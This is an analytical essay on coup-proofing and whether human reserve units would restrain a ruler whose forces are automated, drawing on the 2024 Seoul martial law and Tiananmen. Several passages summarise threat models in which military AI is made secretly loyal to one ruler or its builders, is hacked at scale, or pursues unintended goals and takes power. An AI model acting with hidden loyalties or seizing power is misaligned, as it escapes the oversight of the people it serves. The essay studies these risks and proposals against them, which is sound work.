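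Quinlivan's main evidence is that the regimes he studied survived. Arab states had 55 coup attempts from March 1949 to the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970, while McMahon and Slantchev, probably using a narrower definition, count at least eight from 1950. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats. But he chose regimes that had survived, so we can't tell from his cases how often rulers took the same precautions and still lost power.

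In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin used data from many countries and 16 case studies to examine counterbalancing, which means setting up presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command. Coups against rulers who did this were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new security force increased the odds of an attempt in the following year. In a Hamilton College interview about her 2020 book on the subject (*De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*), she said that rival forces can breed resentment in the army. They also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

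Other researchers disagree about whether coup-proofing prevents coup attempts. An earlier study by Jonathan Powell found that it reduced the number of coups and their chance of success, according to McMahon and Slantchev. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several more studies in which coup-proofing made coups less likely. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk high. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure, since some count only rival forces and others also include money, appointments and surveillance. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best strategy depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers. The best-supported finding is that rival forces make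 coups harder to complete.

Coup-proofing also weakens armies in battle. Quinlivan concluded that Iraq and Syria could not use their full military strength while they diverted resources to protecting their regimes. Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. It attributes poor performance largely to promoting officers for loyalty, limiting realistic training, centralising command and stopping units from sharing information. Iraqi units fought much better late in the war, after Saddam had relaxed these restrictions. This improvement is fairly strong evidence because the country and the enemy stayed the same, though the book covers only a few wars.

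These restrictions would especially harm a unit meant to work without a network, because it depends on officers who decide for themselves and on neighbouring units that can contact one another directly. A ruler who fears a coup tries to prevent both. If she keeps human units but coup-proofs them heavily, they may be no use as a backup.

### The ruler's sum

A simple rule shows when a ruler with an automated force would gain from keeping human units. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real regime. Let *f* be the chance in any year that the machines fail, *u* the chance that someone seriously challenges the ruler while they are down, and *s* the chance that the human units then save her. Let *k* be the added chance each year that the units themselves overthrow her. She gains from keeping them if:

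*f* × *u* × *s* > *k*

If a ruler's automated forces fail in 5% of years, 20% of failures coincide with a challenge to her rule, and human units keep her in power in 60% of those cases, the units lower her yearly risk of losing power by 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. If the units also add 1 percentage point to her yearly risk of a coup, she is safer without them. If the automated forces fail in 15% of years, the benefit rises to 1.8 points, and she is safer keeping the units.

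If an enemy causes the failure by jamming or hacking a ruler's robots, that enemy probably means to attack her, so *u* might be 80% instead of 20%.

| Situation | *f* | *u* | *s* | Yearly benefit | Keep the units if *k* is 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable machines, accidental failures | 5% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 points | No |
| Unreliable machines, accidental failures | 15% | 20% | 60% | 1.8 points | Yes |
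| An enemy disables the machines and attacks | 5% | 80% | 60% | 2.4 points | Yes |
| The enemy also cuts the units' communications and supplies | 5% | 80% | 15% | 0.6 points | No |
| Unreliable machines, and soldiers likely to stand aside | 15% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 points | No |

The fourth case resembles the Gaza border on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked the remote guns and the soldiers behind them together. The fifth follows from Paine's argument. To save the ruler, soldiers have to be willing to fight as well as able to win. If the full force would win 80% of the time, but only a quarter of the soldiers would fight for her and the chance of winning falls in proportion, *s* is 20%.

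The rule treats *k* as fixed, but plotters can choose their moment. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, according to Tom Davidson's summary in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Few soldiers would believe such an announcement while loyal machines are patrolling the capital, but many might when the machines go down.

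Suppose, then, that the human units can rebel only while the machines are down. Let *a* be the chance that they try during a failure and *w* the chance that they succeed. The added coup risk becomes *f* × *a* × *w*, and *f* cancels from both sides:

*u* × *s* > *a* × *w*

Under this version of the rule, how often the ruler's robots break down no longer affects her decision. With *a* at 30% and *w* at 70%, the right side is 21%. If the failures are accidental, the left side is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so she disbands the human units. If an enemy causes the failures, the left side rises to 48% and she keeps them. A ruler therefore keeps human units if she has dangerous enemies, but not if she mainly fears her own soldiers.

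Rulers also differ in how much they have to fear from their officers. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion last unusually long because their leaders share power with commanders they have fought beside. Such a leader might put *k* close to zero. By contrast, Gehlbach, a political scientist, describes a model in which some dictators are better off with no deputy, because a deputy is worth less to them than what it would take to keep him loyal. He calls this the "Idi Amin Principle", after the Ugandan dictator who had no regular right-hand man. Automation might similarly leave more rulers better off without any human soldiers.

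### Cheaper substitutes for an army

A ruler who wants a backup without keeping a full human army could buy a second machine force from another supplier. If each force fails in 5% of years and a tenth of those failures have a cause common to both, both would fail together in only about 0.7% of years. The human units' benefit against accidental failures would then fall to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which would hardly be worth any coup risk.

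A second supplier helps less against an enemy who can jam both forces. If half of the failures have a common cause, both forces fail in about 2.6% of years. If the enemy is ready to attack, human units are then worth about 1.2 percentage points a year, slightly more than the 1% coup risk. A second supplier also adds another company that could switch the robots off or sell access to them.

She could instead keep a small guard with light weapons. Suppose it saves her only 20% of the time but adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of a coup. If the machines are reliable and their failures accidental, the guard's benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 points, twice the added risk. In the same situation, the full army would add 0.4 points more risk than it removes. A cautious ruler would probably prefer the guard. The remaining human units would then be just large enough to defend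 a palace. They could not police a city or hold a border after the robots stopped, so the country would have lost its fallback.

Even a small guard carries some risk if it is stationed in the capital, because plotters have sometimes taken power with only a few battalions while the rest of the army did not intervene. Posting the soldiers far from the capital reduces that risk, but they may then arrive too late to help. Powell describes the opposite problem in existing regimes, where a ruler who depends on a guard at home may be unwilling to send it to fight rebels elsewhere, and the rebellion can then grow.

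### Machines loyal to one person

The most developed argument that rulers will not need soldiers at all is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Their starting point is that even a dictator depends on many people today, including soldiers, officials and workers, and that reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders limits what she can do. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robots could remove this dependence:

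1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots become able to replace soldiers completely.
2. Competition between armies pushes governments to deploy these robots quickly.
3. The robots obey one person, because she commands the armed forces and insists on it, because engineers find it hard to specify when a robot should refuse, or because a crisis leaves no time for safeguards.
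4. That person can then seize or keep power without persuading anyone.

The ruler could later replace her human supporters too, and strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The argument does not require a fully automated army. In the interview, Davidson suggested that 10% of the machines might be enough if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

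Quinlivan's figures for human forces show how useful such machines would be to a ruler. He compared the size of the groups that rulers trusted with the number of people needed to control a country. That number ranges from about 2 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants in the United States to as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 in conflicts like the one in Northern Ireland. The Alawites, the religious minority behind Syria's rulers, were 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1% of Iraqis and could have supplied only about 0.14 per 1,000. To reach 20 per 1,000 with robots, each of those men would have had to control more than 140 of them. A ruler whose relatives could each control that many robots could police a country without fully autonomous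 machines.

Historical cases support the claims that rulers depend on soldiers and that a small force can carry out a coup. The claims about robots that replace soldiers and obey one person are conjecture, and the paper illustrates them with invented scenarios. Davidson and his co-authors say the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, but a ruler who replaced her infantry with ground robots like Ukraine's would still depend on drivers, mechanics and soldiers who bring ammunition.

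Engineers could also build robots that refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with dividing control of military AI among several officials and buying it from several suppliers. These rules might work in a democracy where courts and legislators can inspect what the army buys, but they offer little protection under a dictator who writes the contracts herself. Even in a democracy, robots that must obey both the law and the president would need a way to decide what to do when a court and the president disagree.

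A more serious difficulty for the ruler is that someone has to build and update the machines. The paper warns that a company's executives could make military AI secretly loyal to themselves. If so, the ruler still faces the guardianship dilemma, but with a few engineers and executives in place of the generals. Russian units experienced this kind of dependence when SpaceX cut off their Starlink terminals. A ruler can guard against a disloyal supplier by hiring a rival one, but she may not be able to tell whether either has hidden something in the software. The machines might also have goals that nobody intended. In that case, the paper notes, a coup that relied on them could succeed at first and end with the machines taking power.

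The risk of hacking is another reason for a ruler to keep human soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect many military systems to share software, so an attacker who finds a few flaws might disable or seize most of them at once. They present this as a route to a coup. Such an attack would combine a failure of the automated forces with a challenge to the ruler, and by the calculation above, human units are worth the most when the two coincide.

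The move to machines could also endanger the ruler. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. That finding comes from human forces, and applying it to robots is a guess. But officers who see that a robot army will soon make them unnecessary have the same reason for resentment as officers facing a new human force, and a stronger reason to act before it is ready. A ruler who understood this might keep her human units well paid and fully staffed while the robots were arriving, and disband those units only once they could no longer resist.

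## Whether reserve human units would restrain a ruler

Human units kept as a backup for machines may not restrain a ruler, because soldiers can restrain her only when she needs their cooperation. The best recent example of soldiers restraining a ruler is South Korea, where parliament and the courts have questioned most of the officers involved.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The National Assembly can end martial law by a majority of all its members, so 151 of the 300 lawmakers had to reach the chamber and vote. Yoon sent troops to stop them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024), about 1,500 soldiers took part, with 12 helicopters and more than 10,000 live rounds, which commanders did not hand out to individual soldiers.

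The table combines parliamentary testimony with times from Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) and from the helicopters' radio traffic, which Kang and Kim published in *On the day martial law was declared* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 | An air-traffic colonel refuses to let the helicopters into Seoul |
| 10:59–11:11 | The helicopters wait in the air, then get clearance |
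| 11:40 | The first troops reach parliament by helicopter |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Yoon orders the special forces chief to drag out the people in the chamber |
| 1:02 | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 1:14 | A helicopter lands with more troops and leaves three minutes later |

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace, refused three requests to cross the city because the helicopter crews would not clearly explain their purpose. Won puts the delay at 40 minutes. The radio traffic suggests it was shorter, since the helicopters were only preparing to take off at 10:55 and had clearance 25 minutes after the first refusal. Even the 12 minutes the helicopters spent waiting in the air may have mattered, because the extra troops landed 12 minutes after the vote. Without the wait, the troops might have arrived while lawmakers were still voting, though they would still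 have had to get past the crowd outside.

The first soldiers to arrive broke windows and entered the main building. General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces chief, told parliament a week later that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the door. Kwak asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut the electricity, and they said no. He then halted the operation without telling the president, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*.

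Kwak's account may be too favourable to himself. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports that Kwak passed Yoon's order on to Lee shortly before the vote, including the instruction to cut the power if necessary. Kwak may have relayed the order without expecting anyone to carry it out, or he may have stopped later than he claimed.

A separate force of about 200 came from the Capital Defense Command. About 40 of them entered the grounds and none got into the main building, according to The Korea Times (2024). Colonel Cho Seong-hyun testified that his commander, Lee Jin-woo, had ordered him to go in and pull out the lawmakers, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*. Cho instead told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Lim (2025) reports in *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses*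 that Lee later told a court that Yoon had said to drag people out but had not meant lawmakers.

Counterintelligence officers had orders to seize servers at the National Election Commission, and all seven lawyers in their command objected. According to an opposition lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024), some of the soldiers stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, and a commander reportedly beat a major who questioned the orders. But the resistance was only partial, and the Constitutional Court found that troops at the commission took staff members' phones and photographed the computer system.

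The police chief also obeyed some orders and not others. He testified that he had decided not to arrest lawmakers (Financial News, 2025), but his officers closed the gates, and some lawmakers had to climb over fences.

The court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Its ruling attributes the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by military and police forces" (Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). This is the strongest evidence that the refusals mattered, because the judges were unanimous and had heard 16 witnesses, but they did not try to separate the soldiers' effect from the crowd's. After the vote, the defence minister asked whether troops could go back to the election commission. Told it would be difficult, he said "Outnumbered" (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"*).

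### What happened to the officers who held back

In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak got the shortest term. Kim Hyun-tae, who had warned Kwak on the night that pushing further would be dangerous, got 12 years for his part in blockading parliament, Seoul Shinmun reported. Yoon is appealing a life sentence, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*.

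One team of prosecutors decided that Colonel Cho had in effect refused his orders and did not charge him, but in August 2026 another team indicted him for sending his troops towards parliament at all, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that he had told soldiers waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. This instruction could mean he was avoiding bloodshed or preparing to clear parliament. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill.

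These punishments give officers a strong reason to refuse at the start. They may give less reason to stop halfway, because an officer who has already moved troops faces years in prison either way. If the court gave Kwak a shorter sentence because he stopped, then stopping does bring some reward.

### The drone flights

The plan also included sending drones into North Korea, and these flights went ahead. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years over the flights, finding that they were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Kyunghyang Shinmun reported testimony that the drone commander had kept junior officers out of briefings, so that only lieutenant colonels and above knew about the missions.

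Secrecy probably explains more of this than automation does, because a small helicopter raid could also have been kept secret. But a few people can fly a drone, while the operation at parliament needed hundreds of soldiers who could see for themselves where they were.

### How Beijing replaced the soldiers who refused

In Beijing in 1989, the government overcame refusals by bringing in other units. In May the leadership ordered troops to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near the capital, refused to lead his soldiers in on only a spoken order. Crowds blocked the columns that did set out, and the army pulled back to the outskirts.

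The leaders waited two weeks and assembled an estimated 180,000 to 250,000 troops from several military regions. Other officers took over Xu's army, and its soldiers were among those who shot their way towards the square on the night of 3 June. The troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. One division commander reportedly kept out of radio contact and reached the centre only after the killing, but this changed little because so many other units had come. A military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

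Refusal works best when the ruler is short of both time and replacement troops. Yoon had about 1,500 soldiers and needed to succeed within hours, while the Chinese leaders had more than a hundred times as many and could wait. Their soldiers had also spent the two weeks outside the city, where officers could control what they heard about the protests.

### A reserve and a necessary role

Suppose a ruler has five units, any one of which could clear a square, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. She fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.03%. Now suppose she has a single unit, which can move only if five people cooperate: one to open the armoury, one to fuel the vehicles, one to clear the airspace, one to unlock the weapons and one to pass on the order. If each person has a 20% chance of refusing, the probability that all five cooperate is 0.8^5, or 33%, so she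 fails 67% of the time.

These illustrative figures assume that people decide independently. But one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse, or an arrest may frighten them into obeying. The ruler can also replace anyone who refuses, though that takes time.

A ruler can do without human units kept for emergencies even more easily than Beijing could do without its reluctant divisions. While the machines work, she can send them instead of the soldiers, so a refusal would not hinder her. The reserve restrains her only while the machines are failing. For humans to be a check at all times, some must hold roles that the force cannot do without.

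Such a role also has to stop the force quickly enough:

| Role | How soon the force stops without it | How a ruler could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising launches or attacks | At once | Change the software, or appoint someone willing |
| Arming machines stored without ammunition | Before the operation starts | Arm them early, for an "exercise" |
| Fuelling or charging | Hours to days | Build automatic charging stations |
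| Reloading and servicing | About two days for Ukraine's machine-gun robot | Rotate spare robots |
| Major repairs | Weeks or months | Stockpile machines |

The times are rough estimates, except for the 48 hours between services that the Ukrainian unit reported. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, too short for a strike by mechanics to affect it. Mechanics would matter more to a ruler who had to police a hostile population for years.

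Every necessary role also slows down legitimate operations. If each of five people independently blocks 2% of lawful orders by mistake, almost 10% of those orders fail (1 − 0.98^5), which could be disastrous during an invasion. One answer is to require the approvals only inside the country, so that machines could fire without them at an invader near the border but would need them in the capital. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists approval by several people and geofencing (limiting where a weapon can operate) among possible rules for autonomous weapons. These roles will disappear unless a law or the machine's design protects them, because armies have good military reasons to automate them.

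### Does an idle reserve deter?

Defenders of a reserve can reply that it restrains a ruler even while idle. The machines might fail at any moment, and a ruler who has abused her power would then face armed people who oppose her.

How much this should worry her depends on how long she is exposed. If the machines fail badly once every 20 years on average, the chance of a failure during a period of *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/20):

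| What the ruler does | Time exposed | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes parliament overnight | 6 hours | 0.003% |
| Crushes protests | 2 weeks | 0.2% |
| Rules illegally | 10 years | 39% |

An idle reserve therefore hardly deters a quick seizure of power, but it could deter a ruler who plans to stay, since a 39% chance of facing a hostile army is serious. Still, ten years is plenty of time for her to disband the reserve or fill it with loyal officers, and the Army estimates that rebuilding a full brigade takes 30 months. The machine failure also has to last, because soldiers who have come out against her are in great danger if engineers restart the machines within an hour.

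The reply is much stronger if someone can cause the failure deliberately, for example an engineer who can shut down the control network. But that engineer holds a necessary role, and the reserve's chance comes from the engineer's power to switch the machines off.

### How large a reserve would need to be

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which everyone can aim at everyone else. Each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If *M* machines fight *S* soldiers of equal quality, each destroying opponents at rate *k*:

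d*M*/d*t* = −*kS* and d*S*/d*t* = −*kM*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *M* d*M* = *S* d*S*, so *M*² − *S*² stays the same throughout the battle. This is **Lanchester's square law**. If 1,000 soldiers fight 5,000 machines to the end, the number of machines left is:

√(5,000² − 1,000²) ≈ 4,899

The machines wipe out the soldiers and lose only 101 of their own. To fight them to a draw, each soldier would have to be 25 times as effective as a machine. The outlook improves as machines fail:

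| Machines still working | Result against 1,000 soldiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,899 machines left |
| 2,500 | 2,291 machines left |
| 1,000 | Both sides destroyed |
| 500 | 866 soldiers left |

The reserve could not fight on equal terms unless four-fifths of the machines failed. A smaller failure, such as a faulty update to half the fleet, would not be enough.

The square law exaggerates the soldiers' disadvantage in a city, where buildings stop most of the machines from firing at once. If the soldiers could fight the machines 200 at a time, each group of machines would reduce *S*² by 40,000, and the soldiers could destroy all 25 groups before being wiped out. But they would need to choose where to fight every time, and a ruler with working data links would try to concentrate her machines.

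### What else a reserve would need

A reserve also needs weapons it can reach. At the Nahal Oz base on the Gaza border, the machine guns were locked in storage when Hamas attacked. A ruler who fears her soldiers has a reason to lock up their ammunition. The reserve would need to keep and guard its own weapons and ammunition, including weapons that work against drones.

A reserve's communications must not depend on the network that runs the machines. Otherwise, the ruler can monitor the reserve's messages or cut them off by shutting down the network. Field telephones and runners would be enough within a base, but units in different cities would need their own radios and frequencies.

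A reserve force also needs a separate chain of command. In Seoul, the defence minister told commanders that he was responsible for all military activity and would treat disobedience as insubordination, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law*. Each officer who held back had to defy the same superior, often without knowing what other units were doing.

Finally, soldiers need a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. South Korean law requires them to obey their superiors' official orders. In November 2025 the Defence Ministry proposed allowing soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders without penalty. By February 2026 it had proposed wording that would let them raise objections to an order, and in June it was still reviewing the question (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Opposition lawmakers worry that soldiers would abuse such a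 right and disrupt the chain of command.

That worry is reasonable for ordinary orders, because a soldier under fire cannot stop to debate the law. It is weaker for a short list of orders that are almost never lawful, such as removing lawmakers from parliament. Legal advice also helps. Won credits Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a military lawyer, with keeping the Army's 1st Corps from sending troops. A lawyer in each headquarters would cost far less than a reserve brigade.

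### When a few soldiers can decide the outcome

Lanchester's model assumes that both sides fight to the end, but soldiers in a coup rarely do. They mostly want to join the winning side, so Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in coups in Ghana, treats a coup as a contest of coordination, which even a small group can win.

Singh also applies this to the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters included the heads of the army, police and KGB, and had tanks in Moscow. But state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, defying them, and the plotters looked nervous at their press conference. The coup collapsed within three days, without a major battle.

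The vote in Seoul may have worked in a similar way. Kwak testified that he had been watching parliament on television when Yoon phoned. Once lawmakers had voted, every commander could see that the others knew about the vote, and the troops soon withdrew.

If Singh is right, 1,000 soldiers could matter a great deal against 5,000 machines, as long as people other than the ruler control the machines. Suppose 50 officers command 100 machines each. The outcome depends on what those officers expect one another to do, and a reserve that publicly refuses to support the ruler could change those expectations. If all 5,000 machines obey the ruler directly, the reserve has nobody to persuade, and the square law is the better guide. The number of people who control the machines may matter more than the size of the reserve.

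### Proposals for keeping a human check

One proposal is a legal minimum for human forces. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield, mainly to keep wars politically difficult. They also warn that weapons which replace soldiers threaten representative government. A minimum number is easy to check, but a ruler could meet it with soldiers she never needs, who would not limit her. The American experience with minimum aircraft numbers suggests that such requirements are easy to meet without achieving their purpose. A minimum number of people in control of armed machines would restrain her more, and Forethought's suggested limit on how much autonomous force one person can command would have a similar effect.

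Another way to restrain a ruler is to put regional forces under separate commanders. American state governors command the National Guard in peacetime, which gives it a separate chain of command, its own bases and local loyalties. But the president can take control of it, as Donald Trump did in California in June 2025 against the governor's wishes. Regional forces would be a better check if the national leader needed the consent of a court or legislature to take them over. Regional forces could also make a civil war more likely, as rival forces have elsewhere.

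Buying AI from several suppliers protects against a fault or a secret loyalty in one company's software. It restrains a ruler only if she needs all the suppliers. If any one company's machines can do the job, she can ignore the companies that refuse, much as the Chinese leaders worked around Xu. The government could instead split a necessary function between companies, so that one's system selects targets and another's must approve them. That would be safer at home but slower in war, and a failure of either system would disarm the force.

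The most ambitious idea is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Forethought supports research on "law-following AI", which would obey the law as well as instructions, and notes that engineers and lawyers still have to settle which laws it should follow and how it should recognise a violation. Colonel Cho's case suggests how difficult that is. His lawyers say he mistook a coup for a drill, and a ruler could also tell a machine that a coup was a drill. Two teams of prosecutors with months to investigate disagreed about what Cho had done.

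Machines that can refuse orders would have an advantage over soldiers, because a ruler could not overcome a refusal by switching to another copy of the same software. In Beijing the government could replace a general who refused with one who obeyed. With machines, the ruler would have to change the software, so the people who control updates would be very powerful. If she controls the updates herself, she can remove every machine's ability to refuse at once, which no ruler can do to an army of people. To prevent this, an independent agency could hold the keys needed to install updates, and the machines could reject any update it had not approved.

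Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, distinguish an AI "coach," which soldiers can ignore, from an AI "enforcer," which they cannot. A drone that warns soldiers they are attacking civilians is a coach, and one that threatens to shoot the soldiers is an enforcer. An enforcer might stop more crimes, but it would also give whoever writes its rules a new way to control soldiers.

### When the soldiers are the danger

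Human soldiers have also committed terrible crimes for their rulers. In May 1980, South Korean soldiers shot and killed at least 166 protesters in the city of Gwangju, according to *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (Jang, 2025). The soldiers included paratroopers from the Special Warfare Command, whose chief in 2024 halted the operation at parliament. Jang credits the difference partly to schools, which taught later generations what the army had done. This is plausible, but the situations also differed. By May 1980 the generals already controlled the army, while in 2024 Yoon was trying to use officers who had barely heard of his plan.

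The guardianship dilemma applies to a reserve too, since the separate command, weapons and radios that would help it resist a ruler would also help it overthrow an elected one. South Korea's military seized power in 1961 and again in 1979. Someone who can only withhold approval is less dangerous. An officer who can refuse to clear a helicopter cannot use that power to occupy a capital, although he could block a lawful operation or demand favours for his approval.

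People can also restrain violence that does not depend on their help. In 1968 American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Probasco and Jang describe how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying overhead, landed several times, confronted the officer in charge and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. The soldiers on the ground did not need him, but he could intervene because he saw what was happening and had an aircraft and an armed crew. If a drone had been flying in his place, intervening would have required someone who was watching its video and willing to act.
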